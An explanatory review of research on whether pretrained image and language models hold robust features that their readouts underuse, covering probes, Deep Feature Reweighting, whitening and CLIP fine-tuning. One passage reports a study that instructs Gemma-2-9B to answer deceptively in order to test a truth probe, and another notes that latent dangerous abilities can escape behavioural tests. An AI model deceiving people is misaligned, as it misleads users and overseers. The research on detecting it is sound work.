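# Do large pretrained models already contain robust features that training fails to use?

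## What does it mean for a model to contain a feature it does not use?

A pretrained model is a neural network trained on a very large, general body of data and then adapted or directly applied to narrower tasks. Most current systems for recognising images and answering questions in text begin this way. They can be accurate on ordinary inputs but fail on unusual ones or ones designed to fool them. An image classifier may label a duck as a woodland bird because there are trees behind it, and a language model may give a false answer even though its internal activity distinguishes that answer from the true one. Such findings have led researchers to ask whether these models already contain what they need to avoid the errors. If they do, fixing the errors may take little additional training. The question is hard to settle partly because "contain" has several meanings, and people often treat evidence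 for the weakest as evidence for the strongest.

### Representations, readouts and CLIP

A neural network turns an input into an answer through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The list at a chosen layer, usually one near the end, is the model's representation of the input, a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. A feature is a property of the input that this vector encodes, usually as a direction. If the feature is water, for example, vectors for images with water lie further along that direction than vectors for images without it. The readout is the last step, which turns the representation into an answer. In a standard image classifier, the readout is linear. For each class, the model multiplies each entry of the representation by that class's weight for the entry and adds up the results, then picks the class with the highest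 total.

CLIP, a much-studied model that OpenAI released in 2021, has an unusual readout. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. It consists of an image network and a text network that output vectors in the same space. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and adjusted both networks so that each image's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as its own text's vector and away from the vectors of the other texts in the batch. To classify a new image, the user writes each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the phrase whose vector makes the smallest angle with the image's vector. Researchers call this use zero-shot because the user supplies no training examples.

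Comparing angles in this way amounts to applying a linear readout whose weights the text network computes from the class names. One can replace this zero-shot readout with one fitted on labelled images, without changing CLIP's image representation. When Radford and colleagues did this across 27 datasets, the fitted readout beat the zero-shot readout by 10 to 25 percentage points on most of them, and the two came within three points of each other on only five. Both readouts used the same image vectors, so those vectors must carry information about the classes that the zero-shot readout does not use. Some of the loss comes from ambiguous class names. ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, has one class for cranes that lift loads and another for cranes that fly, and the text network cannot distinguish them from the word "crane" alone.

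A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's frozen representations to find out what they contain. Fine-tuning continues to train the model's own weights on a narrower task, so the representations can change. Fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy, but Radford and colleagues preferred probes for judging pretraining because fine-tuning can hide pretraining's failures by repairing the features. For the same reason, probes are the natural first tool for finding out what a model already contains.

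### Three demands that share the name "robustness"

A model may have to resist misleading cues. In Waterbirds, a benchmark made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, 95% of the training images show a waterbird over water or a landbird over land. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists group sizes that put the number of images with a misleading background at only 240 of 4,795. The bird is called the core feature because it defines the label, while the background is a spurious feature, one that only tends to go with the label in the training data. Those 240 images have little effect on average accuracy, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst.

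Distribution shift refers more broadly to any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formally connects the two ideas by dividing an input into core features, whose distribution for each label is the same in training and testing, and spurious features, whose distribution for each label changes. A broken cue is then one kind of shift. In practice, the term usually refers to changes that can't be divided so neatly, such as a move from photographs to sketches. Radford and colleagues report that a ResNet-101 (a standard image network) makes five times as many mistakes across seven such collections of new images as on ImageNet's own test images. Models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on the new collections, by a predictable amount,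 so the more informative measure is effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker chooses in order to make the model err. Here the unusual inputs do not come from any natural source. Each one is the worst the attacker can find for that model and that image, within a limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the change $\delta$, and the model's loss becomes

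$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \text{loss}(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The limit may apply to the overall length of the change (the $\ell_2$ norm) or to the largest change in any single pixel (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still gets right under such an attack.

Success at one of these demands does not carry over to the others and can even hurt, so a claim that a model "has robust features" is incomplete unless it specifies the demand. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty image models trained on adversarial examples and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinarily trained models did. They argue that an attacker can concentrate the whole allowed perturbation on the core features if a model uses only those, but must spread it out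 if the model also uses the background. With the per-pixel limit, the effect appears in their analysis only when the spurious feature is larger in scale than the core one. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found exceptions in a simplified theoretical model and matching synthetic data, where per-pixel perturbations reduced reliance on the spurious feature if it was only moderately reliable or if the core feature was easy enough to separate.

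### Four senses of "the model contains feature F"

The word "contains" also needs a careful definition, because it has four common meanings, and each requires more evidence than the one before.

1. F is decodable. Somebody who has labels for F can train a probe that recovers F from the representation.
2. F reaches the scores. Before a model settles on an answer it gives every candidate a score, and the difference between two candidates' scores is the logit margin. F reaches the scores if the margin moves with F, even where it moves too little to change the winner.
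3. F is causal. If an experimenter changes F inside the model and leaves the rest alone, the model's answers change.
4. F is decodable in the worst case. One readout, fixed in advance, recovers F even when an attacker may perturb every input within a stated limit.

These conditions make progressively stronger claims, but a feature can meet a later one without meeting an earlier one. For example, a representation could encode a feature that no small perturbation disturbs while the model's readout gives it no weight. That feature would meet the fourth condition but fail the third. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports a small experiment on a vision transformer that counted black shapes. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps one vector per patch, plus a summary vector from which it reads the answer. In the final layers, a probe could read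 the total count from a single shape's vector with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing that vector with one from an image with a different count didn't change the answer. The middle layers showed the opposite mismatch, with probes recovering the count poorly even though the same replacement changed the answer. The images were simple and synthetic, so the experiment is little evidence of how often this happens in larger models, but it shows that probe accuracy alone can't establish whether a model uses a feature.

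### Why a probe shows only that a feature is decodable

The limit comes from how probing works. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes two separate rounds of training. Researchers first train the model on its own task. They then freeze it and train a second classifier to predict a property from the model's representations, using labels for that property. The model's later layers and readout take no part in the second round, so the resulting accuracy measures the representation and probe together and need not be related to anything the model does next.

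Much of a probe's success can come from the probe itself rather than from the model being probed. A photograph's raw pixels contain all the information in the photograph, so a powerful enough classifier with enough examples can learn to recognise a duck from them. That doesn't show that the pixels already represent the concept of a duck. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure the probe's contribution. They probed ELMo, an early pretrained language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They also built a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, which the word kept wherever it appeared. These labels contain no grammatical information, so a probe can succeed on them only by memorising which word got which label. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between accuracy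 on the real task and accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control-task accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are nearly tied on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer does almost as well on random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparisons between layers have the same problem. A linear probe had slightly higher accuracy on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer and the probe uses that.

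*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for requiring a word like "love" to always carry the same label, when in English it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. It argues that this makes the control task trivial and unlike natural language. It proposes instead measuring how much information the representation adds beyond a simpler version of itself. According to Belinkov, later work found the two criteria almost equivalent. Under either criterion, a probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, and even networks with random weights give surprisingly strong baselines.

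A model may not use a property even when a linear, selective probe recovers it well above baseline. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, since it never varied. A probe still recovered tense from one model's representations with 82.8% accuracy, against 50% for guessing and 82.9% for a comparable model whose training sentences did vary in tense. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With random word vectors instead, accuracy for that type of model dropped to about 61%. The result complicates probing large pretrained models, because general training data will leave traces of many properties that any particular task does not need.

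A probe used to detect reliance on spurious features may also rely on them itself, by picking up something that only correlates with its target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

Showing that a feature is causal requires intervening on it. Early interventions gave mixed results. In one that Belinkov describes, researchers used a probe to adjust a language model's representations of grammatical number, and the model got better at matching verbs to subjects. In another, researchers removed properties such as part of speech from the representations and found that how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much the model's performance fell without it. More recently, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a truth probe,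 which tells true statements from false ones, for Google's language model Gemma-2-9B and instructed the model to answer deceptively. They split the model's activations into small components and ranked these by how closely each aligned with the probe, then by how strongly the model's true/false margin responded to it. The top of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing components that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, while removing an equal number that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

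The contrast was smaller in the repeat runs, where removing the shared components flipped 10.5% of answers and removing the probe-only ones flipped 5.9%. The removals also did not make the model honest. In one batch of 800 statements, they changed "true" to "false" 86 times and "false" to "true" only 4 times. Still, most of what this probe read was not what the model's answers depended on most.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports the kind of result that makes the hidden-feature idea attractive. On a task with about fifty candidate answers, a probe on the final layer picked out the right one in 73.9% of the cases where the language model itself had answered wrongly, about 37 times the rate of chance. The correct answer was therefore decodable at the last stage before the output in most of these cases. But probe accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs, and it doesn't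 show whether this information affected the model's scores or would survive an adversarial input. Finding out would require examining the scores and testing the model with an attack.

### A worked example with two features

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how a representation can contain a feature while the model relies more on another. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, equally often. The representation consists of a core feature $c$ and a spurious feature $s$. The core feature is $c = y + z$, where $z$ is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The spurious feature is also $+1$ or $-1$ and equals $y$ in 95% of training cases.

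The most accurate readout adds up the evidence from both. Seeing the value $c$ multiplies the odds in favour of $y = +1$ by $e^{2c}$, and seeing $s = +1$ multiplies them by $0.95/0.05 = 19$. In logarithms the score is

$$2c + (\ln 19)\,s \approx 2c + 2.94\,s,$$

and the readout answers $+1$ when the score is positive. When the cue agrees with the label, this is right 99.3% of the time. When the cue misleads, $c$ has to overcome a deficit of 2.94, which it does in only 31.8% of cases. The average is about 96.0%.

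Nothing has gone wrong in training here, because no readout does better on this distribution. The cue alone would already score 95%, so the core feature earns its place with a single extra point. The penalty grows with the reliability of the cue:

| Cue equals label in | Weight on cue | Average accuracy | Accuracy where cue misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 88.8% | 62.1% |
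| 90% | 2.20 | 93.0% | 46.1% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 96.0% | 31.8% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99.0% | 9.7% |

The first row also shows how to fix the problem. Suppose we keep the representation from the 95% case fixed and fit a new readout to the same two numbers, but on balanced data, where the cue agrees with the label only half the time. The cue now carries no information about the label, so its weight falls to zero, and accuracy is 84.1% in both groups. That is 52 points higher than before where the cue misleads, but average accuracy on data like the original training set drops by 12 points.

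In this example the original readout does use the core feature. Its weight is 2, it moves the score in every case, and a large enough change in $c$ flips the answer, so it is decodable, reaches the scores and is causal, but the cue outweighs it when the two conflict. The core feature would drop out entirely only if the cue agreed with the label in every training case. "Unused" in this literature often means underused, which affects what an experimenter should expect to find inside the model.

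By worst-case decodability, however, the spurious feature is the more robust one here. If an attacker can shift each entry by up to 0.5, the accuracy of the refitted readout, which depends on $c$ alone, falls from 84.1% to 69.1%. A readout that uses only the sign of the cue loses no accuracy, because $+1$ shifted by 0.5 is still positive. It still averages 95% on data like the training set and gets every misleading case wrong. Training against the attacker would therefore push the model back towards the spurious feature.

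### Elicitation and acquisition

Refitting the readout is a case of elicitation, which means getting a model to use what it already represents. Acquisition is training that gives the model information or features it did not have. If the representation in the example had held only $s$, no readout could have done better than chance on balanced data, however many examples it was fitted on. The core feature would have had to come from further training of the network itself. Even the successful refit used new information, because the balanced data was needed to identify which of the two numbers defines the label. Elicitation always involves some such signal, so the distinction between elicitation and acquisition depends on how much information the signal has to supply.

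The line is harder to see in real models. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) examined small models that answer questions about traffic scenes, and separated two kinds of wrong answer. In a "perceptual failure", no linear probe can find the relevant fact, often the direction an object is facing. In a "cognitive failure", a probe finds the fact but the model still answers wrongly. The first seems to call for acquisition and the second for elicitation, but both diagnoses depend on probes and share their limits. As they note, a fact may be present without being linearly encoded. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) draw the line by behaviour instead. They say training elicits a capability when it makes the model produce more often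 what it could already produce within a realistic number of attempts, and creates one when it brings new behaviour within reach. They limit the attempts because a language model gives almost every sequence of words some tiny probability, so without a limit almost any behaviour would count as something the model could already produce. The same problem arises if a model is said to contain any feature that could be decoded from it.

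Improving a model takes less work if it already contains the needed feature but doesn't use it than if the feature is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues reduced large image classifiers' dependence on backgrounds and textures by refitting the last layer, which took minutes on a single graphics processor. If the feature is missing, refitting the last layer does not help, and the developer has to find the data and computing power to teach the model that feature.

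Whether a model lacks an ability or merely fails to use it also affects how far a test of its behaviour can be trusted. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can score exactly the same before any further training. If the ability is dangerous, a failed test is reassuring only when the model lacks the ability, because someone might bring out a latent one with a few examples and little computing power. Teaching a model an ability it lacks takes more effort, and the amount is more predictable. If the ability is desirable, such as resisting misleading cues, a poor score may lead a developer to reject a representation that needed only a better readout.

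## Can retraining only the last layer stop a model relying on misleading cues?

Refitting the readout solved the problem in the two-feature example because the representation was built to contain the core feature. Nobody knows in advance whether a real network's representation contains it. Kirichenko and colleagues investigated this on Waterbirds, where each training image belongs to one of four groups according to its bird and background. The two groups with matching backgrounds contain 3,498 and 1,057 images, and the two with misleading backgrounds contain 184 and 56.

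### What a network learns from Waterbirds

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of four versions of the Waterbirds data. In three versions, the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% and 100% of the images, respectively. The fourth showed the birds on plain grey. They tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same birds against grey.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
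|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

In this training, the network in the third row was shown no birds on the wrong background. It classifies only 38.4% of its worst group correctly on ordinary images, which is worse than guessing. With the backgrounds removed, it reaches 94%, almost as high as the network trained on grey images. The network wasn't retrained between the two tests, so its original last layer must already have been using information about the bird, but the background outweighed it when both were present.

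A further check supports this reading. Kirichenko and colleagues scored each bird without its background and each background without its bird, and the two scores added up to roughly the score for the complete image. The two-feature example is additive in the same way. The effect also occurs when the task is to name the background and the bird is the misleading cue. A network trained on images where the two always matched scored 36.1% on its worst group, and 92.7% once the birds were removed.

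Some of the gap between the table's columns may come from unfamiliar clutter, though. The network in the last row was trained only on grey images, so it could not have learned the background shortcut, yet it also drops to 75.2% on ordinary images.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

If the readout gives the background too much weight, a new readout might fix the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method for this Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). It works as follows:

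1. Train the whole network on the original, unbalanced images in the usual way. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Compute the representations of some held-out images whose groups are known, and rescale each entry to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
4. Keep all the images from the smallest group, and draw equally many at random from each of the other groups.
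5. Fit a new last layer to this balanced set by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to exactly zero.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times with new random draws, and average the weights.

The penalty matters because there is so little data. On Waterbirds, the new layer learns weights for 2,048 entries from about 500 images. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy falls from 92.9% to 87.7%.

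They compared DFR with several other methods on Waterbirds and three further benchmarks. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell whether someone's hair is blond, and gender is the misleading cue because blond men make up only 1% of the images. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the misleading cues are words like "never", which tend to appear with contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to tell whether an online comment is toxic, and the misleading cue is whether it mentions a group such as Muslims or women. The strongest competitor was Group DRO, which trains the whole network while giving extra weight to whichever group of training examples currently has the highest loss.

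| Benchmark | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | DFR, worst group | Average accuracy, ordinary training to DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 98.1% to 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% to 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 82.8% to 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 92.1% to 87.2% |

DFR roughly matches Group DRO on three of the four, although it needs group labels only for the held-out data, while Group DRO needs them for the entire training set. Average accuracy drops, as it did in the two-feature example, because the cue helps on data like the training set.

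On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer on balanced images probably works by using features the network already has, not by teaching it new ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining only the last layer on these images gave 93.1% accuracy on the worst group, whereas retraining every layer from scratch on them gave 35.6%. The few hundred images were enough to choose among existing features but far too few to teach a network to recognise waterbirds.

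Retraining the last layer did less to reduce reliance on texture. When an object's shape and surface texture point to different classes, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chooses the class that matches the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Retraining the last layer on a version of ImageNet with the natural textures removed raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Most of the larger shift towards shape therefore required changing the representation. Retraining only the last layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.0% to 65.1%.

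### How much comes from pretraining

The image networks in these benchmark comparisons were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, so they might have learned the core feature from pretraining, from the benchmark's own training images, or from both. To separate these sources, Kirichenko and colleagues left out one training stage at a time and fitted a new last layer on top of the resulting network.

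| Network beneath the new last layer | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on the benchmark | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Trained on the benchmark only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, nearly all the useful features came from ImageNet pretraining. The benchmark has too few images to train a good network from scratch, and 53.9% is barely better than guessing. The network's 94% on grey backgrounds is therefore good evidence that a pretrained model can keep a core feature through biased training, but much weaker evidence that biased training teaches the feature. On CelebA, training on the benchmark contributed more than pretraining did.

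*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared many architectures and pretraining methods on four image datasets. On all but the chest X-rays, networks with higher ordinary accuracy before DFR also had higher worst-group accuracy after it. A strong pretrained model with standard training did much better than specialised robustness methods applied to a weaker model. Features from ordinary training were also highly competitive with those from specialised methods such as Group DRO. These results suggest that the specialised methods help mainly by changing how the last layer weighs the features, and that the choice of pretrained model has more influence than these methods on which features are available.

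### When the core feature is much harder than the cue

Other researchers had been more pessimistic about what networks learn. In 2020, Shah and colleagues reported an "extreme simplicity bias", in which a network relies entirely on the simplest predictive feature and does not use a more complex one that predicts the label equally well. The same year, Hermann and Lampinen built synthetic datasets on which some predictive features could not be recovered from the representation. If that were the normal outcome, retraining the last layer would not help, because the representation would lack the features it needed.

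Kirichenko and colleagues re-examined the dispute with images from the Dominoes family, which Shah and colleagues had also used. Each image stacks one small picture on another. The upper picture is a handwritten 0 or 1, and the two digits are very easy to tell apart. The lower picture is harder to classify and defines the label. It shows a 7 or a 9 in one version, a coat or a dress in the second, and a car or a truck in the third. During training, the upper picture agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of images. The networks started from random weights, so pretraining could not have supplied the core feature.

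At 100% the networks relied entirely on the upper digit and scored 0% on the worst group, as Shah and colleagues would predict. Kirichenko and colleagues then froze the networks and fitted a linear probe for the lower picture on balanced images. Because features learned for one kind of picture often help with another, they also trained baseline networks on the upper digits alone and probed those for the lower picture. The probes reached 92.5% on 7 against 9, 92.1% on coats against dresses and 61.4% on cars against trucks, where guessing would give 50%.

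When the cue was right in 95% or 99% of training images, the probes beat this baseline on all three versions and came close to the accuracy of a network trained without the cue. When the cue was always right, only the probe for 7s and 9s clearly beat the baseline, with 99% accuracy. The probe for coats and dresses was still accurate, but no more accurate than a probe on a network that had never seen clothes, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the network learned about clothes in training. The probe for cars and trucks was near the baseline of 61.4%, which left little for a new readout to use.

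Shah and colleagues examined the networks' answers under a perfect correlation, while Kirichenko and colleagues examined the representations and also tested weaker correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits shows how these two approaches can give different results. A small network had to sort digits into five classes, each associated with a colour.

| Colour matches the class in | Ordinary training, worst group | After DFR, worst group |
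|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained on data with no link between colour and class scored 94.5%. A more reliable cue therefore damaged the representation, but much less than it damaged the network's answers.

If the core feature is missing, the network has to learn it through more training, though not necessarily on more data. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, revisited the case of cars and trucks with a perfect cue. Shah and colleagues had tried larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles, but none of these got a network to use the vehicle. Yunis trained a series of small networks on the same images, each from a fresh start. After each round, he found the three input directions to which each layer's weights responded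 most strongly and barred all later networks from using them.

To see what a network relied on, Yunis replaced one half of each test image with the same half from the other class and kept the label. In the early rounds, swapping the digits caused errors on almost 100% of images, while swapping the vehicles changed nothing. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 70% of images. The networks had learned to use the vehicle from images that had been available all along. The accuracy of a probe for the vehicle rose only from 65.1% to 69.3%, with a spread of 3.9 points in the later rounds, so probing alone would hardly have revealed this change in behaviour.

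The technique did not work on larger image networks, apparently because they could represent the same information along new directions. Yunis then penalised each network directly for having representations similar to those of earlier ones. A probe on the combined features of several networks pretrained this way on small ImageNet images correctly classified 35.7% of a different image collection, compared with 29.8% for networks trained separately without the penalty. In language modelling, neither this penalty nor several alternatives gave a clear improvement. The penalty made the representations less alike, but the networks' predictions stayed much the same.

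### Why balanced data matters

DFR changes two things at once, because it retrains the last layer on images that are both new and balanced. In 2023 LaBonte and colleagues reported that new images helped even when they were as unbalanced as the training set. That would be surprising, because a cue that is just as reliable in the new data should be just as useful to the retrained layer. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tried to explain the result in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025).

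They began with a hypothesis about neural collapse, in which the representations of a class's training images move towards their average late in training. The majority group would dominate that average, so a last layer fitted to collapsed representations would suit the majority. The representations of held-out images would not have collapsed. Refitting on them would also push the last layer towards the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between its boundary and the nearest examples. In some settings, this classifier has the best worst-group accuracy.

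To look for collapse, Hill and colleagues measured

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_A\,\Sigma_R^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_A$ describes the spread of representations within classes, $\Sigma_R$ describes the spread between the class averages, and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. The measure approaches zero as the classes collapse. Computing it exactly would have taken about 150 gigabytes of memory for a ResNet-50, so they devised an estimate based on random vectors that needs about two megabytes.

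Neither part of the hypothesis held. The measure dropped in the first few passes through the data and then levelled off well above zero, even in runs more than three times the usual length. Its values on training and held-out images were within a factor of ten of each other. The margins did not explain the gains. A group's smallest margin was at best moderately correlated with its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53, and the new last layer was still some way from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps.

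Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data fixed. For a fair comparison, they also gave the held-out images to the networks with ordinary training. Retraining the last layer tended to raise worst-group accuracy when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and to lower it when the held-out set was worse balanced. On the four benchmarks at their natural ratios, retraining the last layer without any balancing either lowered worst-group accuracy or made no clear difference.

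The earlier gains turned out to depend on hidden differences in how the data were balanced. On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues took their held-out images from the official validation set, which is more balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, they compared the new last layer with a network weakened by a poor choice of class-balancing method. Another method, Automatic Feature Reweighting, fits its last layer without group labels. It gives each held-out image a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma \hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the probability the original network gave to the correct class. With $\gamma = 4$, an image that got a probability of 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one of the same class that got 0.9. The images a biased network gets wrong come disproportionately from the minority groups, so the weighting brings the groups closer to balance.

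The success of retraining the last layer can also depend on whether the network has already trained on the minority images used to fit it, as well as on balance. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the new layer to balanced images that the network had already trained on, accuracy on CelebA's worst group was only 80.7%. It was 89.0% when they left that group out of the network's training and then used the same kind of balanced set. They argue that a network represents minority images it has trained on differently from new ones, so a last layer fitted to familiar images works less well on new ones. On Waterbirds the two procedures performed about equally.

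Hill and colleagues' findings are mostly consistent with the claim that the features were already there, and in one respect strengthen it. A last layer fitted at a given ratio did about as well as a whole network trained at that ratio, with the closest match on CivilComments and the loosest on CelebA. If training every layer on balanced data adds little to training only the last layer on it, the frozen representation must already hold most of what balanced training would have produced. But the findings contradict the idea that refitting brings out the core feature without a signal such as DFR's group labels. Hill and colleagues add that no substantial theory yet explains why ordinary training learns core features alongside spurious ones.

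The data needed to retrain the last layer is not always available. Kirichenko and colleagues contrast their work with that of Rosenfeld and colleagues (2022) on domain generalisation, where a model must work in a setting from which its developers have no data. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that a last layer fitted on the new setting did very well, so ordinary training had produced useful features there too. But they called this "cheating" because it uses data that the problem rules out. Their alternative, DARE, rescales the features of each training setting by their mean and covariance, and applies an approximate version of the same correction to the new setting.

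### Doing without group labels

A verbal description of the cue can replace group labels. *$A^2$* (2026) describes two such methods for zero-shot models. Roboshot uses a language model to describe helpful and misleading features for a task, converts the descriptions into directions in the model's vector space, then strengthens the helpful components of each input and suppresses the misleading ones. TIE shifts each image's vector away from a direction that represents the cue. Both methods leave the network unchanged, but a person or another model still has to identify the likely misleading cue.

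Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rely on a general assumption about cues instead. Their starting point is that the usual way of fitting a linear probe favours features that vary a lot. Most probes include a penalty on the squared size of their weights. Suppose two features predict the label equally well, but one has a standard deviation of 5 and the other of 1. The first needs only a fifth of the weight to move the score by the same amount, and so incurs only a twenty-fifth of the penalty. In general the penalty amounts to

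$$\tau\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $\tau$ sets its strength, $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the representation along direction $k$, and $v_k$ is the probe's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. Directions with low variance are expensive to use. If the background varies more than the bird does, the probe will lean towards the background even when the bird is the better guide.

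Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a related result for linear regression on data where only the core feature determines the label, apart from random noise. With no penalty, the fitted model does not rely on the spurious feature on average. With a penalty it can, and this reliance grows with the penalty over a range that includes the value giving the lowest error on ordinary test data. Tuning a probe's penalty for average accuracy can therefore introduce some dependence on the cue. This cause differs from the one in the two-feature example, where the cue carried information that the noisy core feature lacked.

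Whitening removes the preference by transforming the representation so that its entries are uncorrelated and every direction has the same variance. Holstege and colleagues whitened the representation of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 before fitting an otherwise ordinary probe. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points without using group labels or changing the network. Rescaling each entry separately, as many probes do, was about ten points worse than leaving the representation unchanged, because it doesn't remove the correlations between entries. Whitening also helped on CelebA. It improved DFR on Waterbirds, but not significantly on the other two benchmarks.

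The Waterbirds gain is strong evidence of an underused feature, since the probe had the same representation and labels before and after whitening. But whitening only helps if the misleading cue is one of the high-variance features. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) more directly finds and removes the spurious features, which also improved linear classifiers on the worst group. On MultiNLI, whitening made the probe rely on lower-variance features as intended, but worst-group accuracy hardly changed. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature there, and that a model may need them to judge how two sentences relate.

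## Why does fine-tuning CLIP lose robustness to new kinds of images?

Deep Feature Reweighting works because its last layer learns from images chosen to make the misleading cue useless. New training data often makes CLIP less robust, however. Developers can adapt CLIP to ImageNet's photographs by fitting a new last layer or by fine-tuning the whole image network, called the encoder. Both methods raise accuracy on ImageNet but often lower it on sketches, paintings and other unusual images. The new last layer may be the cause, in which case the encoder still holds everything it did before, or training may have changed the encoder itself. A better last layer can fix the first problem but not necessarily the second.

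### Measuring effective robustness

Measuring effective robustness requires a prediction of how well a standard model would do under shift. For models trained only on ImageNet, accuracy on shifted images follows accuracy on ImageNet along almost a straight line once each accuracy $a$ is converted to its logit, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted this line for ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure:

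$$\text{logit}\,\beta(a) = 0.9225\,\text{logit}(a) - 0.4896.$$

Here $\beta(a)$ is the accuracy on ImageNetV2 that one would expect from a standard model with accuracy $a$ on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

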